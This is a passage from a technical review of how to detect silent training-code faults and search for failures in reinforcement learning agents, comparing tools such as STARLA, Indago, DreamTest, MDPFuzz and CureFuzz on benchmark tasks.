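Another way to find faults in training code is to check the run itself. Gou and Lu did this with a step ledger, which records every step on both sides of the link between the environment and the trainer. The environment's half contains the observation it gave, the action it received and what it returned. The trainer's half contains what it received and sent. If the environment's half lists a reward of −3.2 for step 4,017 and the trainer's half lists 0, the ledger shows that the reward went wrong at that step.

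In tests on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher, the ledger caught all 585 faulty runs and identified the first wrong value in each. It found no differences in the 81 runs without a boundary fault. This is partly true by definition, since a boundary fault is a difference between the two sides and the ledger compares them. But the experiment does show that the method is practical, because it added a median of 3 per cent to the training time on Pendulum and didn't change the results of training. The records can be large, at about 150 megabytes per run on Hopper.

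The ledger doesn't need a fault-free run for comparison, which matters most when the environment and the trainer are on different machines. Gou and Lu also tried comparing the final weights with those of a fault-free run. On one machine, this caught every fault that had affected training. It didn't work between two machines, because their physics simulators gave results that differed in the last digit at the first step, which was enough to produce different weights. The ledger still caught and located all 21 kinds of fault when the environment ran on a laptop and the trainer on a workstation.

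A less demanding option is to record only the number, length and return of the episodes on the environment's side and compare these with the trainer's log. This catches many faults in rewards and episode endings, as well as mistakes in the log itself, which the step ledger can't detect. It misses wrong observations and actions because they don't make the two sets of totals differ. The record has to be on the environment's side because a similar record on the trainer's side caught none of the boundary faults, since the values in it had already changed before they reached the trainer.

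These comparisons cannot detect a fault inside the environment. If a simulator calculates the wrong reward but sends it correctly, both sides of the comparison contain the same wrong number. A badly designed reward function goes undetected for the same reason.

### Faults in real libraries

Gou and Lu list nine real faults that raised no error. They found some while building their own system, and other developers had reported the rest.

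| Where | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| RLlib | An agent with no last observation got a reward of 0 instead of its real reward |
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | The library dropped rewards that an agent earned during its opponent's move |
| PettingZoo 1.22 | Some continuous actions became whole numbers |
| SuperSuit | Information from the reset replaced the last observation of the episode |
| MAPPO's wrapper for SMACv2, a multi-agent combat game | The trainer learned from filler steps for dead agents as if they were real |
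| Gymnasium 1.3 | In one mode, the log left out the first reward and one step of nearly every episode |
| CleanRL with Gymnasium 1.3 | The log contained no episodes at all |
| RLlib 2.53 | The log showed one agent's return instead of the total for agents that shared a module |
| Gou and Lu's own specification | A program written to follow it produced a logged return of 0 |

Five of these are boundary faults, and four affect only the log. CleanRL's developers had specified an older version of Gymnasium, so that fault appears only when someone uses CleanRL with the newer version.

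A very simple environment exposed the fault in Gymnasium. Its episodes last five steps and give rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so every episode should have a return of 15. Gymnasium logged 15 for the first episode in each copy of the environment and 14 for every later one. In an ordinary task, where nobody knows the exact return in advance, an error of this size would look like normal variation.

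## How does a search find functional faults in a trained policy?

The simplest way to look for functional faults is to run the agent from random starting states, but a good agent rarely fails in such runs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. If one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of safe driving, a manufacturer would have to drive a test car at least 100 million miles to find out whether it is worth releasing.

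Simulated runs cost less, but there can still be too many of them. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing, using 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000. A tester who ran it 10,000 times would have a 91 per cent chance of seeing no fall at all. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the number of episodes N has to satisfy

(1 − 1/110,000)^N = 0.05,

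which gives about 330,000 episodes, more than the training took. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested were less reliable, but even they failed in only 226 of 100,000 random tests on Cart Pole and 56 on Mountain Car.

A search reduces the number of runs needed by using earlier runs to decide what to try next. STARLA, the tool that Zolfagharian and colleagues built to find functional faults, is a good place to start because later methods change parts of it.

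### How STARLA works

STARLA is a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this over several generations. STARLA's candidates are whole episodes, each stored as a list of states and actions. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Run the agent from random starting states to get a starting population. Both experiments used 1,500 episodes.
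2. Score every episode with three fitness functions.
3. Splice pairs of episodes together (crossover) and occasionally change a state within an episode (mutation).
4. Choose the next population, and archive every episode that passes a set threshold on at least one fitness function.
5. After at most ten generations, run the archived episodes in the simulator and keep those that the agent really produces and that end in a failure.

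The search creates most new episodes by splicing, which needs no simulator. This saves time but can produce episodes that could never happen.

The search tries to make all three fitness functions as small as possible. For an episode e with n steps, they are:

- **Return:** f₁(e) = r′(e), the total reward.
- **Predicted fault probability:** f₂(e) = 1 − P(e), where P(e) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that e contains a functional fault.
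- **Certainty:** f₃(e) = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of the action chosen at step i and qᵢ is the probability of the next most likely action.

If the highway car goes straight with probability 0.50 and turns left with probability 0.45, that step adds only 0.05 to the sum. A small disturbance could make the car turn instead, so an episode full of such steps is worth altering. The certainty score helps when an episode has a high return and a low predicted risk, because the other two functions would not lead the search to explore it.

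The thresholds depend on the task. Zolfagharian and colleagues used a return of 70 for Cart-Pole and −180 for Mountain Car, a fault probability of 95 per cent and a certainty of 0.04. They set some of these by experiment and warn that harder tasks may need more tuning.

### Grouping states by their Q-values

The classifier behind f₂ has to learn from a few thousand episodes, but those episodes contain about 250,000 different states in Cart-Pole. Hardly any state occurs twice. STARLA therefore groups states that the agent values alike. It divides each action's Q-value by a bucket width d and rounds up, and two states belong to the same abstract state if the results match for every action:

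⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for all a.

For example, one state has Q-values (3.2, 4.7) and another has (3.9, 4.1). Dividing each value by a width of 1 and rounding up gives (4, 5) for both, so they fall in the same abstract state. With a width of 0.5, the results are (7, 10) and (8, 9), so they fall in different abstract states.

The rule doesn't guarantee that the agent chooses the same action in all states of a group, although Zolfagharian and colleagues say the agent does. For example, with a width of 1, (4.2, 4.7) and (4.7, 4.2) both round up to (5, 5), but the agent prefers a different action in each.

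The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For each abstract state, its input records whether the episode passed through that state, but not when. The training data for Cart-Pole consisted of the 1,500 random runs and 611 episodes from the agent's own training. STARLA is more likely to sample later training episodes, since early ones show how a much weaker agent behaved. If training lasted 1,000 episodes, the last would be 1,000 times as likely to be sampled as the first.

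The bucket width matters a great deal:

| Bucket width | Cart-Pole: abstract states | Cart-Pole: accuracy | Mountain Car: abstract states | Mountain Car: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% | 256,826 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% | 160,142 | 88% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% | 59,169 | 99% |
| 5 | 134 | 84% | 19,019 | 99% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% | 890 | 99% |
| 500 | – | – | 93 | 99% |
| 10,000 | – | – | 9 | 93% |

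At the narrowest bucket width, the classifier is no more accurate than a program that labels every episode free of functional faults, which would be right for about 65 per cent of the Cart-Pole episodes and 80 per cent of the Mountain Car episodes. Very wide buckets group safe states with dangerous ones. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose a width of 1 for Cart-Pole and 500 for Mountain Car.

The accuracies are high partly because the classifier receives the complete episode, including the states just before the cart leaves the track. Predicting a failure from the starting state alone is much harder.

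### Crossover, mutation and replay

For crossover, STARLA picks an episode, favouring fitter ones, and chooses a random point in it. It then looks for another episode that passes through the same abstract state and swaps the steps that follow in each. Suppose one Cart-Pole episode brings the cart near the right-hand border and then recovers, while another passes through the same abstract state and leaves the track. Crossover produces an episode with the beginning of the first and the ending of the second.

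Mutation changes one state slightly, in a way that could happen in reality. For the highway car, it might change the weather or add small black rectangles to the camera image to imitate dust. In Cart-Pole, it shifts the position, speed or angle. STARLA then runs the agent from the altered state to get the rest of the episode. This takes simulator time, but each search ran only about 130 mutated episodes.

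Finally, STARLA replays each spliced episode to check whether it is real. It puts the simulator in the episode's starting state and lets the agent act. If the agent picks a different action from the recorded one, STARLA shows the agent the recorded state in place of the simulator's state. If the agent still picks a different action, STARLA discards the episode.

Some of the failures may therefore occur only because the agent acted on a state that the simulator was not in. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the replacement by arguing that real sensors are imprecise and that the two states were similar. The cosine distance between them was below 0.25 in 94 per cent of cases in Cart-Pole and 99 per cent in Mountain Car. But cosine distance compares only the proportions of the numbers in two states. If every number in one state were five times as large as in the other, the distance would be zero,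 even if one cart was near the centre and the other at the border. The replacement also resembles the adversarial attacks that they criticise for producing unrealistic states, although it uses states from recorded episodes.

### What STARLA found

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the search 20 times on each task and compared it with random testing that used the same number of simulator runs. They counted the runs in two ways. If a supplier provides the starting population with the agent, those 1,500 episodes don't count toward the total, and any faults in them don't count as discoveries. Otherwise, both the episodes and their faults count.

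| Task | Starting episodes | Episodes run | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Faulty episodes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA's lead over random testing is 32 per cent in Cart-Pole and 19 per cent in Mountain Car when the starting episodes are left out of its testing budget, and 25 and 11 per cent when they are included. The differences are statistically significant but modest for a search that took an average of 89 minutes in Cart-Pole and 65 in Mountain Car. Zolfagharian and colleagues accept that random testing might find more faults than STARLA in the same time when the simulator is fast.

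The Cart-Pole agent left the track in a third of random episodes, so a tester would hardly need a search to find a failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues attribute the high number of faults to standard reward functions that do little to prevent them, and they expect far fewer in real agents. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how STARLA would perform when failures are rare. A search would be most useful then, but the classifier would have few failures to learn from.

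STARLA also works only for agents with a fixed list of actions, because the bucket rule needs a Q-value for each action and the certainty score needs a second-best action. An agent that can set a steering angle to any value in a range has neither.

The reward function affects this search in two ways. Zolfagharian and colleagues assume that the reward is not noisy or binary, so that a low return can guide the search. If the reward favours dangerous driving, as it does in the highway example, f₁ steers the search away from fast crashes and the other two functions have to compensate. The reward also affects which states count as similar, because similarity is based on Q-values, which estimate future reward. If the reward function ignores some danger, a dangerous state and a safe one could be grouped together.

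### Rules that describe the failures

A list of 2,000 failures is of little use to a developer unless someone can say what they have in common. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate faulty from sound episodes, using the same abstract states as input. Each path through a tree gives a rule. One of the Cart-Pole rules was:

not S₅ and S₁₂ and S₂₃.

An episode is faulty under this rule if it passes through abstract states 12 and 23 but never through 5. To interpret the rule, the researchers looked at the real positions, speeds and angles grouped into each abstract state. In states 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right-hand border and the pole leans strongly to the right. The agent has to push the cart right to save the pole, and this takes the cart off the track. In state 5, the cart is farther from the border and the pole is closer to upright, so the agent has room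 to recover.

In Cart-Pole, the rules had a median precision of 98.75 per cent and a median recall of 98.9 per cent. In Mountain Car, the figures were 96.25 and 93 per cent. However, half of the test episodes were faulty, and precision falls when faults are rarer. If an agent failed in only 0.2 per cent of episodes, and the rules had the same error rates as in Cart-Pole, only about one in seven of the episodes they flagged would be faulty. All the faulty episodes also came from STARLA and all the sound ones from random runs, so the trees may partly have learned to recognise how an episode was generated.

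### Predicting failure from the starting configuration

Other methods search for a dangerous test configuration and leave the rest of the episode to the agent, so they don't splice episodes or replace states. To save simulator runs, they use a surrogate model, which takes little compute to predict whether a test would fail.

A well-trained agent fails too rarely for a surrogate to learn from, so Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on records from the agent's own training, when it failed often. To choose a test, they drew many random starting conditions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. They tested five agents per task. The median number of episodes needed to make the humanoid fall was 33, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, it was five instead of 1,000. The method works only if the final agent fails in roughly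 the same situations as its weaker predecessors.

A search like this exaggerates how often an agent fails, since it concentrates on hard tests. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving each result a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ wᵢcᵢ.

Here cᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed. The weight wᵢ is the probability of meeting that test in normal use divided by the probability that the search would choose it. If a test is 50 times as likely to come up in the search as in normal use, a failure on that test counts as one fiftieth. In the driving simulator, 750 weighted tests were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability, while random testing needed 11,000.

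Indago, the tool described in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, adds a search to this idea. Its surrogate, a small neural network, learns from the configuration of each training episode and whether the agent failed. In a parking task, the configuration gives the target space, the car's heading, the occupied spaces and the starting position. Indago leaves out the start of training, when the agent acts almost at random and fails everywhere.

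The search usually starts from a configuration in which the agent failed during training. The trained agent may now handle that configuration well, but a small change could make it fail again. Indago calculates how strongly each number in the configuration affects the predicted probability of failure, then changes the number with the strongest effect. If that number is the car's heading, the search might turn the car to face away from its parking space. Hill climbing repeats this on a single configuration and keeps each improvement, while a genetic algorithm works with a population of configurations.

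The table gives the average number of failures among 100 proposed configurations. The Indago rows use the guided changes and start from training failures.

| Method | Parking | Walking humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest predicted risk among random configurations | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

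The surrogates used to get these results were poor classifiers. In the parking task, only 24 per cent of the configurations that the surrogate marked as failures were real failures, and it missed 83 per cent of all failures. Such a model can still help a search, because it only has to indicate which changes make a failure more likely.

The 42 driving failures were mostly alike. The paper measures how evenly failures spread over different kinds of behaviour, from 0 to 100 per cent. In the driving task, the genetic algorithm scored 13 per cent and hill climbing scored 87 per cent. The paper therefore recommends hill climbing unless only the number of failures matters.

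A search that starts from old failures may add nothing beyond what replaying them would find. In the parking task, replaying the training failures made the finished agent fail 31 times, more than either version of Indago did. The paper therefore also tested agents that had easier training and rarely failed again when their old failures were replayed. Replay found one or two failures per task for these agents, while Indago, starting from random configurations, found 3 in parking, 12 with the humanoid and 10 in driving. Here the surrogate predicted how close an episode would come to failure, measured in driving, for example, by how far the car strayed from the centre of the road.

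The failures were also avoidable. When the researchers continued training the agents on the failed configurations, the agents learned to pass them.

Indago doesn't use the reward, so a wrong reward function can't directly distort the search. But it needs a clear pass or fail for every training episode, and someone has to define what counts as failing.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, extended Indago to look for failures that differ from one another. Their tool, Indago-Nexus, scores each configuration on its predicted failure probability and on its distance from the tests already chosen. Because the two scores can conflict, the search keeps every configuration that no other beats on both. It then picks either the one most likely to fail or the best compromise between the two scores. The compromise usually gave better results. Bartlett and colleagues counted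 distinct failures by grouping the paths the agents took. Indago-Nexus found up to 83 per cent more distinct failures than Indago in driving and up to 40 per cent more in parking.

### Predicting the whole episode

Indago's surrogate makes its prediction from the configuration alone. *DreamTest* uses the full record of each training episode to learn a world model, which predicts an episode step by step.

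The model turns a new configuration into an internal starting state. At each step, it predicts what the agent will do, what the agent will observe next, the reward, whether the episode ends and whether an ending there would be a failure. It feeds these predictions into the next step, so the whole episode runs inside the model, without the simulator or the real policy. DreamTest generates several such imagined episodes for each configuration. The score of one of them is

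Σ (probability that the episode ends at step t) × (predicted failure at step t),

and the configuration's score is the average over all of them. Suppose an imagined car has a 20 per cent chance of ending its episode at a sharp bend, where the predicted failure is 0.9, and otherwise reaches the finish, where it is 0.1. The score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The paper also corrects two weaknesses in how earlier studies evaluated surrogates. One was that they judged predictions against results recorded during training, though the agent kept changing afterwards. When the DreamTest researchers ran the finished agent on 4,547 recorded parking configurations, about 60 per cent of the recorded failures had become passes. A surrogate that predicted the old results perfectly would have been wrong about most of those failures. Some results may also have changed by chance, since each configuration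 was rerun only once.

The other weakness was that earlier studies counted every failure, even when a search had started from a known failure and returned it again. DreamTest counts a failure only if its configuration, compared to four decimal places, differs from that of every recorded failure. In one driving experiment, a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, of which 33 were exact copies of old ones.

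This correction casts doubt on Indago's 42 driving failures. A genetic search that the researchers paired with a single surrogate of Indago's type found an average of only 0.4 new driving failures in 50 tests. The new rule is still lenient, because a road that differs from a known failure by a fraction of a degree counts as new. The researchers therefore also grouped the failures by behaviour, and DreamTest covered the most groups in most comparisons.

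With both corrections, the researchers combined several surrogates with several search methods and gave each combination 50 simulator runs. The table shows the best combination for each task.

| Task | New failures, DreamTest | New failures, best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Walking humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 |

These DreamTest results use the average prediction of ten separately trained models, and the other surrogates in the table had the same advantage. The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Hill climbing worked best in parking, but scoring 3,000 random configurations and testing the top 50 worked better in driving, so a tester with a new agent wouldn't know in advance which to use.

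Simulating the episode helped most where the outcome depended on a long series of events. When the researchers removed this step and predicted failure directly from the trained model's representation of the configuration, the driving score fell from 0.393 to 0.177 on a measure of how well the model ranks failures above passes. The humanoid score barely changed. The humanoid's configuration is its initial posture and motion, which may largely decide whether it falls.

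DreamTest learns to predict the reward but doesn't use it to calculate the failure score. Like Indago, it relies on a pass or fail label for each training episode. It also needs a record of every step, which a supplier may not have kept.

### Testing the hardest tasks first

Lin and colleagues' Prior Random Testing, published in July 2026, works without training records or a surrogate. It assumes that an agent is most likely to fail at the hardest version of its task and that a person can tell which version that is. In Cart Pole, the hardest starts have the cart far from the centre and moving fast, with the pole already tilting. In Mountain Car, the hardest start has the car at rest at the bottom of the valley.

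The method spreads its tests as evenly as possible but gives priority to the edges of the allowed range. Suppose a setting can vary from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method tries 1 next because it is 0.3 from the nearest test, while 0.5, the midpoint of the widest gap, is only 0.2 away. When tests have several settings, the method chooses a value for one setting at a time, starting with the setting that has the largest gap. To choose a value for the next setting, it considers only earlier tests with a similar value for the one it just chose.

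If the hardest cases lie in the middle, as in Mountain Car, a formula moves the edges to the middle. On a scale from 0 to 1, it turns t into 0.5 − t in the lower half and 1.5 − t in the upper half, so both 0 and 1 become 0.5.

Lin and colleagues measured how many tests it took to find the first failure, averaged over 20 attempts:

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 |
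| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 |
| Walking humanoid | 525 | 1,261 |

These agents failed in at most 0.23 per cent of random tests, so this is a more demanding trial than STARLA's. The method saved at least 80 per cent of the tests in the first three tasks and 58 per cent with the humanoid. The saving was probably smaller for the humanoid because it has 47 settings. Setting each to one end of its range or the other gives about 140 trillion combinations, so the advice to test the extremes narrows the search very little.

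In Mountain Car, the guess about difficulty was slightly wrong. The failures clustered around position −0.3 rather than at the bottom of the valley, at about −0.5. MDPFuzz, the reward-guided tool described earlier, needed fewer tests in Mountain Car if its preparation isn't counted.

Prior Random Testing never uses the reward, so it does not depend on assumptions about the reward function. It relies on the tester's knowledge of the task and on the range of settings the tester allows. To test how reliable that knowledge is, Lin and colleagues mapped the failures of agents trained with eight different algorithms on the three simpler tasks. Within each task, the agents tended to fail in the same hard regions regardless of the algorithm. Some agents also had isolated failures elsewhere, which the method can find only because it keeps testing across the whole range.

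## Which test generators find the most faults?

Many of the other tools for testing agents use fuzzing. In ordinary software testing, a fuzzer makes random changes to valid inputs and feeds them to a program to see whether it crashes. For a trained agent, the input is a test configuration, which papers on fuzzing call a seed. The fuzzer keeps a pool of seeds and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a seed from the pool.
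2. Change it slightly, for example by moving another car a few metres.
3. Run the agent from the changed configuration.
4. Record the test if the agent fails. Otherwise, add the configuration to the pool if the run looks promising.

In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) change only the starting configuration, for two reasons. Changing the scene in the middle of a run can create a sequence of events that could never happen, and one strange decision is rarely a failure. They tested the second point by forcing a trained car in a simulator to steer fully left or right at random moments. The car recovered in all 1,000 runs when they did this in one frame out of 100, and crashed in only 11.5 per cent of runs when they did it in half the frames.

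### How each generator chooses its tests

MDPFuzz, the tool that Pang and colleagues built, favours seeds where a small change has a large effect on the return. It measures this sensitivity as

|r(s) − r(s + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖,

where r(s) is the return from seed s and Δ is a small random change. A seed with twice the sensitivity is twice as likely to be picked. After a run without a crash, MDPFuzz keeps the new configuration if its return was lower than that of the seed it came from. It also keeps the configuration if the run went through an unusual sequence of states, a rule known as coverage guidance. Two statistical models estimate how common each state is and how common each pair of consecutive states is. Together they give a probability density for the whole run,

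p(s₀) · Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ),

and MDPFuzz treats a run as new if this is below 0.01. The calculation took 0.25 seconds in a driving task, while comparing a run with 1,000 stored runs one by one took 54 seconds.

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) found that the coverage guidance added little. Mazouni and Gotlieb first repaired several bugs in the original code. In one task, for example, the pool had filled up with the final states of runs instead of their initial states. After the repairs, a version without coverage guidance found more faults than the full MDPFuzz in three of the four original tasks. They then rewrote both versions from the published description and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The version without guidance found at least as many faults as the full version in every task, and 33 per cent more in CARLA. Both versions beat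 random testing in six of the seven tasks.

The original paper reported the opposite. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that its simpler version still calculated coverage but ignored the result, which would have slowed it down.

CureFuzz replaces the statistical models with a measure of curiosity. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, use two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its output for the states that the agent visits. A large copying error means that the fuzzer has seen few similar states. CureFuzz gives each seed the score

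e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd,

where r is the return, i is the average copying error over the run, and d is how far the final state moves after a small change to the seed. The weights α, β and γ set the balance. The fuzzer therefore prefers seeds with a low return, unfamiliar states or an unstable outcome.

SeqDivFuzz saves simulator time by stopping some test runs early. Kang and colleagues explain that it uses a neural network to compare the states in a run with those in stored runs, and stops the run if they are too similar. This could cut off a run that starts like a stored one but would have ended in a new kind of failure.

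*Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) generates configurations with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. The model first learns what normal configurations look like. Further training rewards it for configurations that lead the agent to an unfamiliar final state. Later papers call this tool G-Model.

Quality-diversity search looks for failures that differ from one another. Mazouni and colleagues describe each run by two numbers, such as a spaceship's position and descent speed when it first touches the ground. The MAP-Elites algorithm divides the possible values into a 50-by-50 grid, keeps the test with the lowest return in each cell, and alters these tests to produce new ones. With 5,000 tests on Lunar Lander, the algorithm found about three times as many failures as random testing, and the failures filled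 nearly three times as many cells.

The choice of the two numbers matters more for Novelty Search, a variant that ignores the return and looks only for new behaviour. On BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, it found 90 per cent more failures than random testing when it used one pair of numbers and about 20 per cent fewer when it used another. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a later paper by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, uses randomness in the test runs to define a general description of behaviour, so the tester doesn't need to know the task well.

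### Twelve hours on three tasks

Kang and colleagues published the broadest comparison of these tools in July 2026. They gave each of the five tools and random testing 12 hours on Mountain Car, BipedalWalker and CARLA, and repeated every experiment five times. The agents failed in 1.1 per cent of random tests on Mountain Car, 1.6 per cent on BipedalWalker and 7.2 per cent on CARLA. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication, but they don't say whether its coverage guidance was on.

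The table gives the averages. QDFuzz is their name for quality-diversity search.

| Method | Mountain Car: tests | Mountain Car: unique crashes | BipedalWalker: tests | BipedalWalker: unique crashes | CARLA: tests | CARLA: unique crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
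| QDFuzz | 453,012 | 5,455 | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |
| G-Model | 247,001 | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every task, and random testing came second in the two simpler ones. On Mountain Car, 1.31 per cent of MDPFuzz's tests crashed, compared with 0.91 per cent of random tests. But random testing ran 40 per cent more tests because it spends no time choosing them, so MDPFuzz found only 2 per cent more crashes. CureFuzz's tests also crashed more often than random ones, at 1.21 per cent, but it ran only a seventh as many.

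Some of the low totals come from tools that stopped early. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds as they run, and both ran out of seeds within four hours on Mountain Car and eight hours on BipedalWalker. In every BipedalWalker run, CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes. It may drop each seed after that seed's first crash, in which case a longer test would not have raised its total.

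A generator's speed matters less on CARLA, where a test takes about 18 seconds, presumably most of it in the simulator. Every method therefore ran roughly 2,000 tests, and the choice of tests made more difference. About 15 per cent of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 7 per cent of random tests.

However, the CARLA results for MDPFuzz and QDFuzz varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 55 per cent of the average for MDPFuzz, or about 160 crashes, and 68 per cent for QDFuzz, but under 5 per cent for random testing. The paper's significance tests produce one grade per method for all three tasks together, so they don't show whether MDPFuzz's lead on CARLA alone could be due to chance.

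Speed probably also explains why earlier papers ranked the tools differently. He et al. reported 658 crashes for CureFuzz on BipedalWalker and 126 for MDPFuzz. The original MDPFuzz ran only about 6,600 changed tests on that task in 12 hours, while the version Kang et al. used ran 54 times as many. The hardware also differed, so the faster code may not account for the whole increase.

A time limit favours fast methods, while a limit on the number of tests would favour methods whose tests are more likely to find faults. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz had the highest crash rate, at 5.6 per cent, followed by MDPFuzz at 3.3 per cent and random testing at 1.8 per cent. If each test required an hour with a real robot, QDFuzz would probably be the better choice. *DreamTest* avoids the effect of speed by giving every method the same number of simulator runs.

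Kang and colleagues also measured how early the crashes came, using the area under the curve of crashes found over time. On BipedalWalker, random testing scored 48,439, almost exactly what a steady rate of discovery would give. MDPFuzz scored 77,815, about 9 per cent more than a steady rate would give for its total, so it found slightly more of its crashes in the first half of the testing period than in the second. Their other efficiency measure, mutations per crash, was about one for MDPFuzz on Mountain Car and nearly 1,000 for G-Model. Only one in 76 of MDPFuzz's tests crashed, so this measure can't include every test it ran. It may count the successive changes between an original seed and a crash.

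A tester who needs only one failure may prefer a different method. In the first-failure counts by Lin and colleagues, random testing needed fewer tests than MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model or MAP-Elites on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander:

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 |
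| G-Model | 658 | 836 | Over 96,000 |

The two studies are consistent. A fuzzer benefits most after it has found a weak spot, because it can return to the same seed and produce more failures nearby, so counting only the first failure doesn't measure that benefit.

### How many different crashes are there?

In these results, crashes that are almost identical can each count as "unique". Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting configuration or the agent's path differs. If a car hits a wall, then hits it again after the tester moves its starting point by a centimetre, those count as two unique crashes. They argue that two such crashes can have different causes, such as misjudging a distance in one and reacting too slowly in the other. This is possible, but the definition also counts the crashes separately when the cause is the same.

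It particularly helps MDPFuzz. When a changed seed leads to a crash, the original seed stays in the pool, and its high sensitivity makes the fuzzer likely to choose it again, so one weak spot can produce many unique crashes.

Kang and colleagues measured variety with two metrics from Bartlett and colleagues. Both count groups of similar crashes, one grouping them by starting configuration and the other by the agent's behaviour during the run.

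| Method | BipedalWalker: starts | BipedalWalker: behaviour | CARLA: starts | CARLA: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

The paper's text describes SeqDivFuzz's 8.0 on BipedalWalker as a score for behaviour, but its table lists it under starting configurations, and this report follows the table. The minimum score is probably 2.0, because the formula that chooses the number of groups needs at least two. Every method scored 2.0 for behaviour on Mountain Car.

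The ranking on CARLA changes completely under this measure. MDPFuzz found the most crashes but had the lowest behaviour score, 2.0 in all five runs. G-Model found 188 crashes, compared with MDPFuzz's 291, but its crashes fell into about five times as many groups. A developer looking for a variety of weaknesses to repair would probably learn more from G-Model's crashes.

The low score is probably due to how MDPFuzz chooses seeds. It reuses sensitive seeds, makes small changes and keeps the changes that lower the return, which Kang and colleagues warn can trap a search around a few weak spots. Its CARLA crashes came from slightly more varied starting configurations than those of random testing, so the car seems to have failed in the same few ways from different starts. On BipedalWalker, though, MDPFuzz's crashes were nearly as varied as those of random testing, so a high crash count doesn't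 always mean low variety.

The groups seem to correspond to real differences, at least in the small sample that Kang and colleagues examined. In one BipedalWalker group, the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards. In another, it failed to recover its balance and fell backwards.

Other ways of counting can give other rankings. He and colleagues divided the range of each setting into equal parts and counted crashes in the same cell of the resulting grid as one. For a CARLA car trained to imitate an expert driver, the averages were:

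| Parts per setting | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 60.0 |

With a coarse grid, CureFuzz finds barely more distinct crashes than MDPFuzz, but with the finest grid it finds almost three times as many. G-Model finds far fewer than MDPFuzz with the coarse grid and slightly more with the finest, although the latter difference is within the margin of error.

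How varied the failures appear also depends on which part of them is compared. On Lunar Lander, quality-diversity search found failures with much more varied landings than random testing did, but with final states up to 30 per cent closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the ship touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the terrain. These failures count as many faults if the developer needs to correct the landing, but as one if the developer needs to correct the slide.

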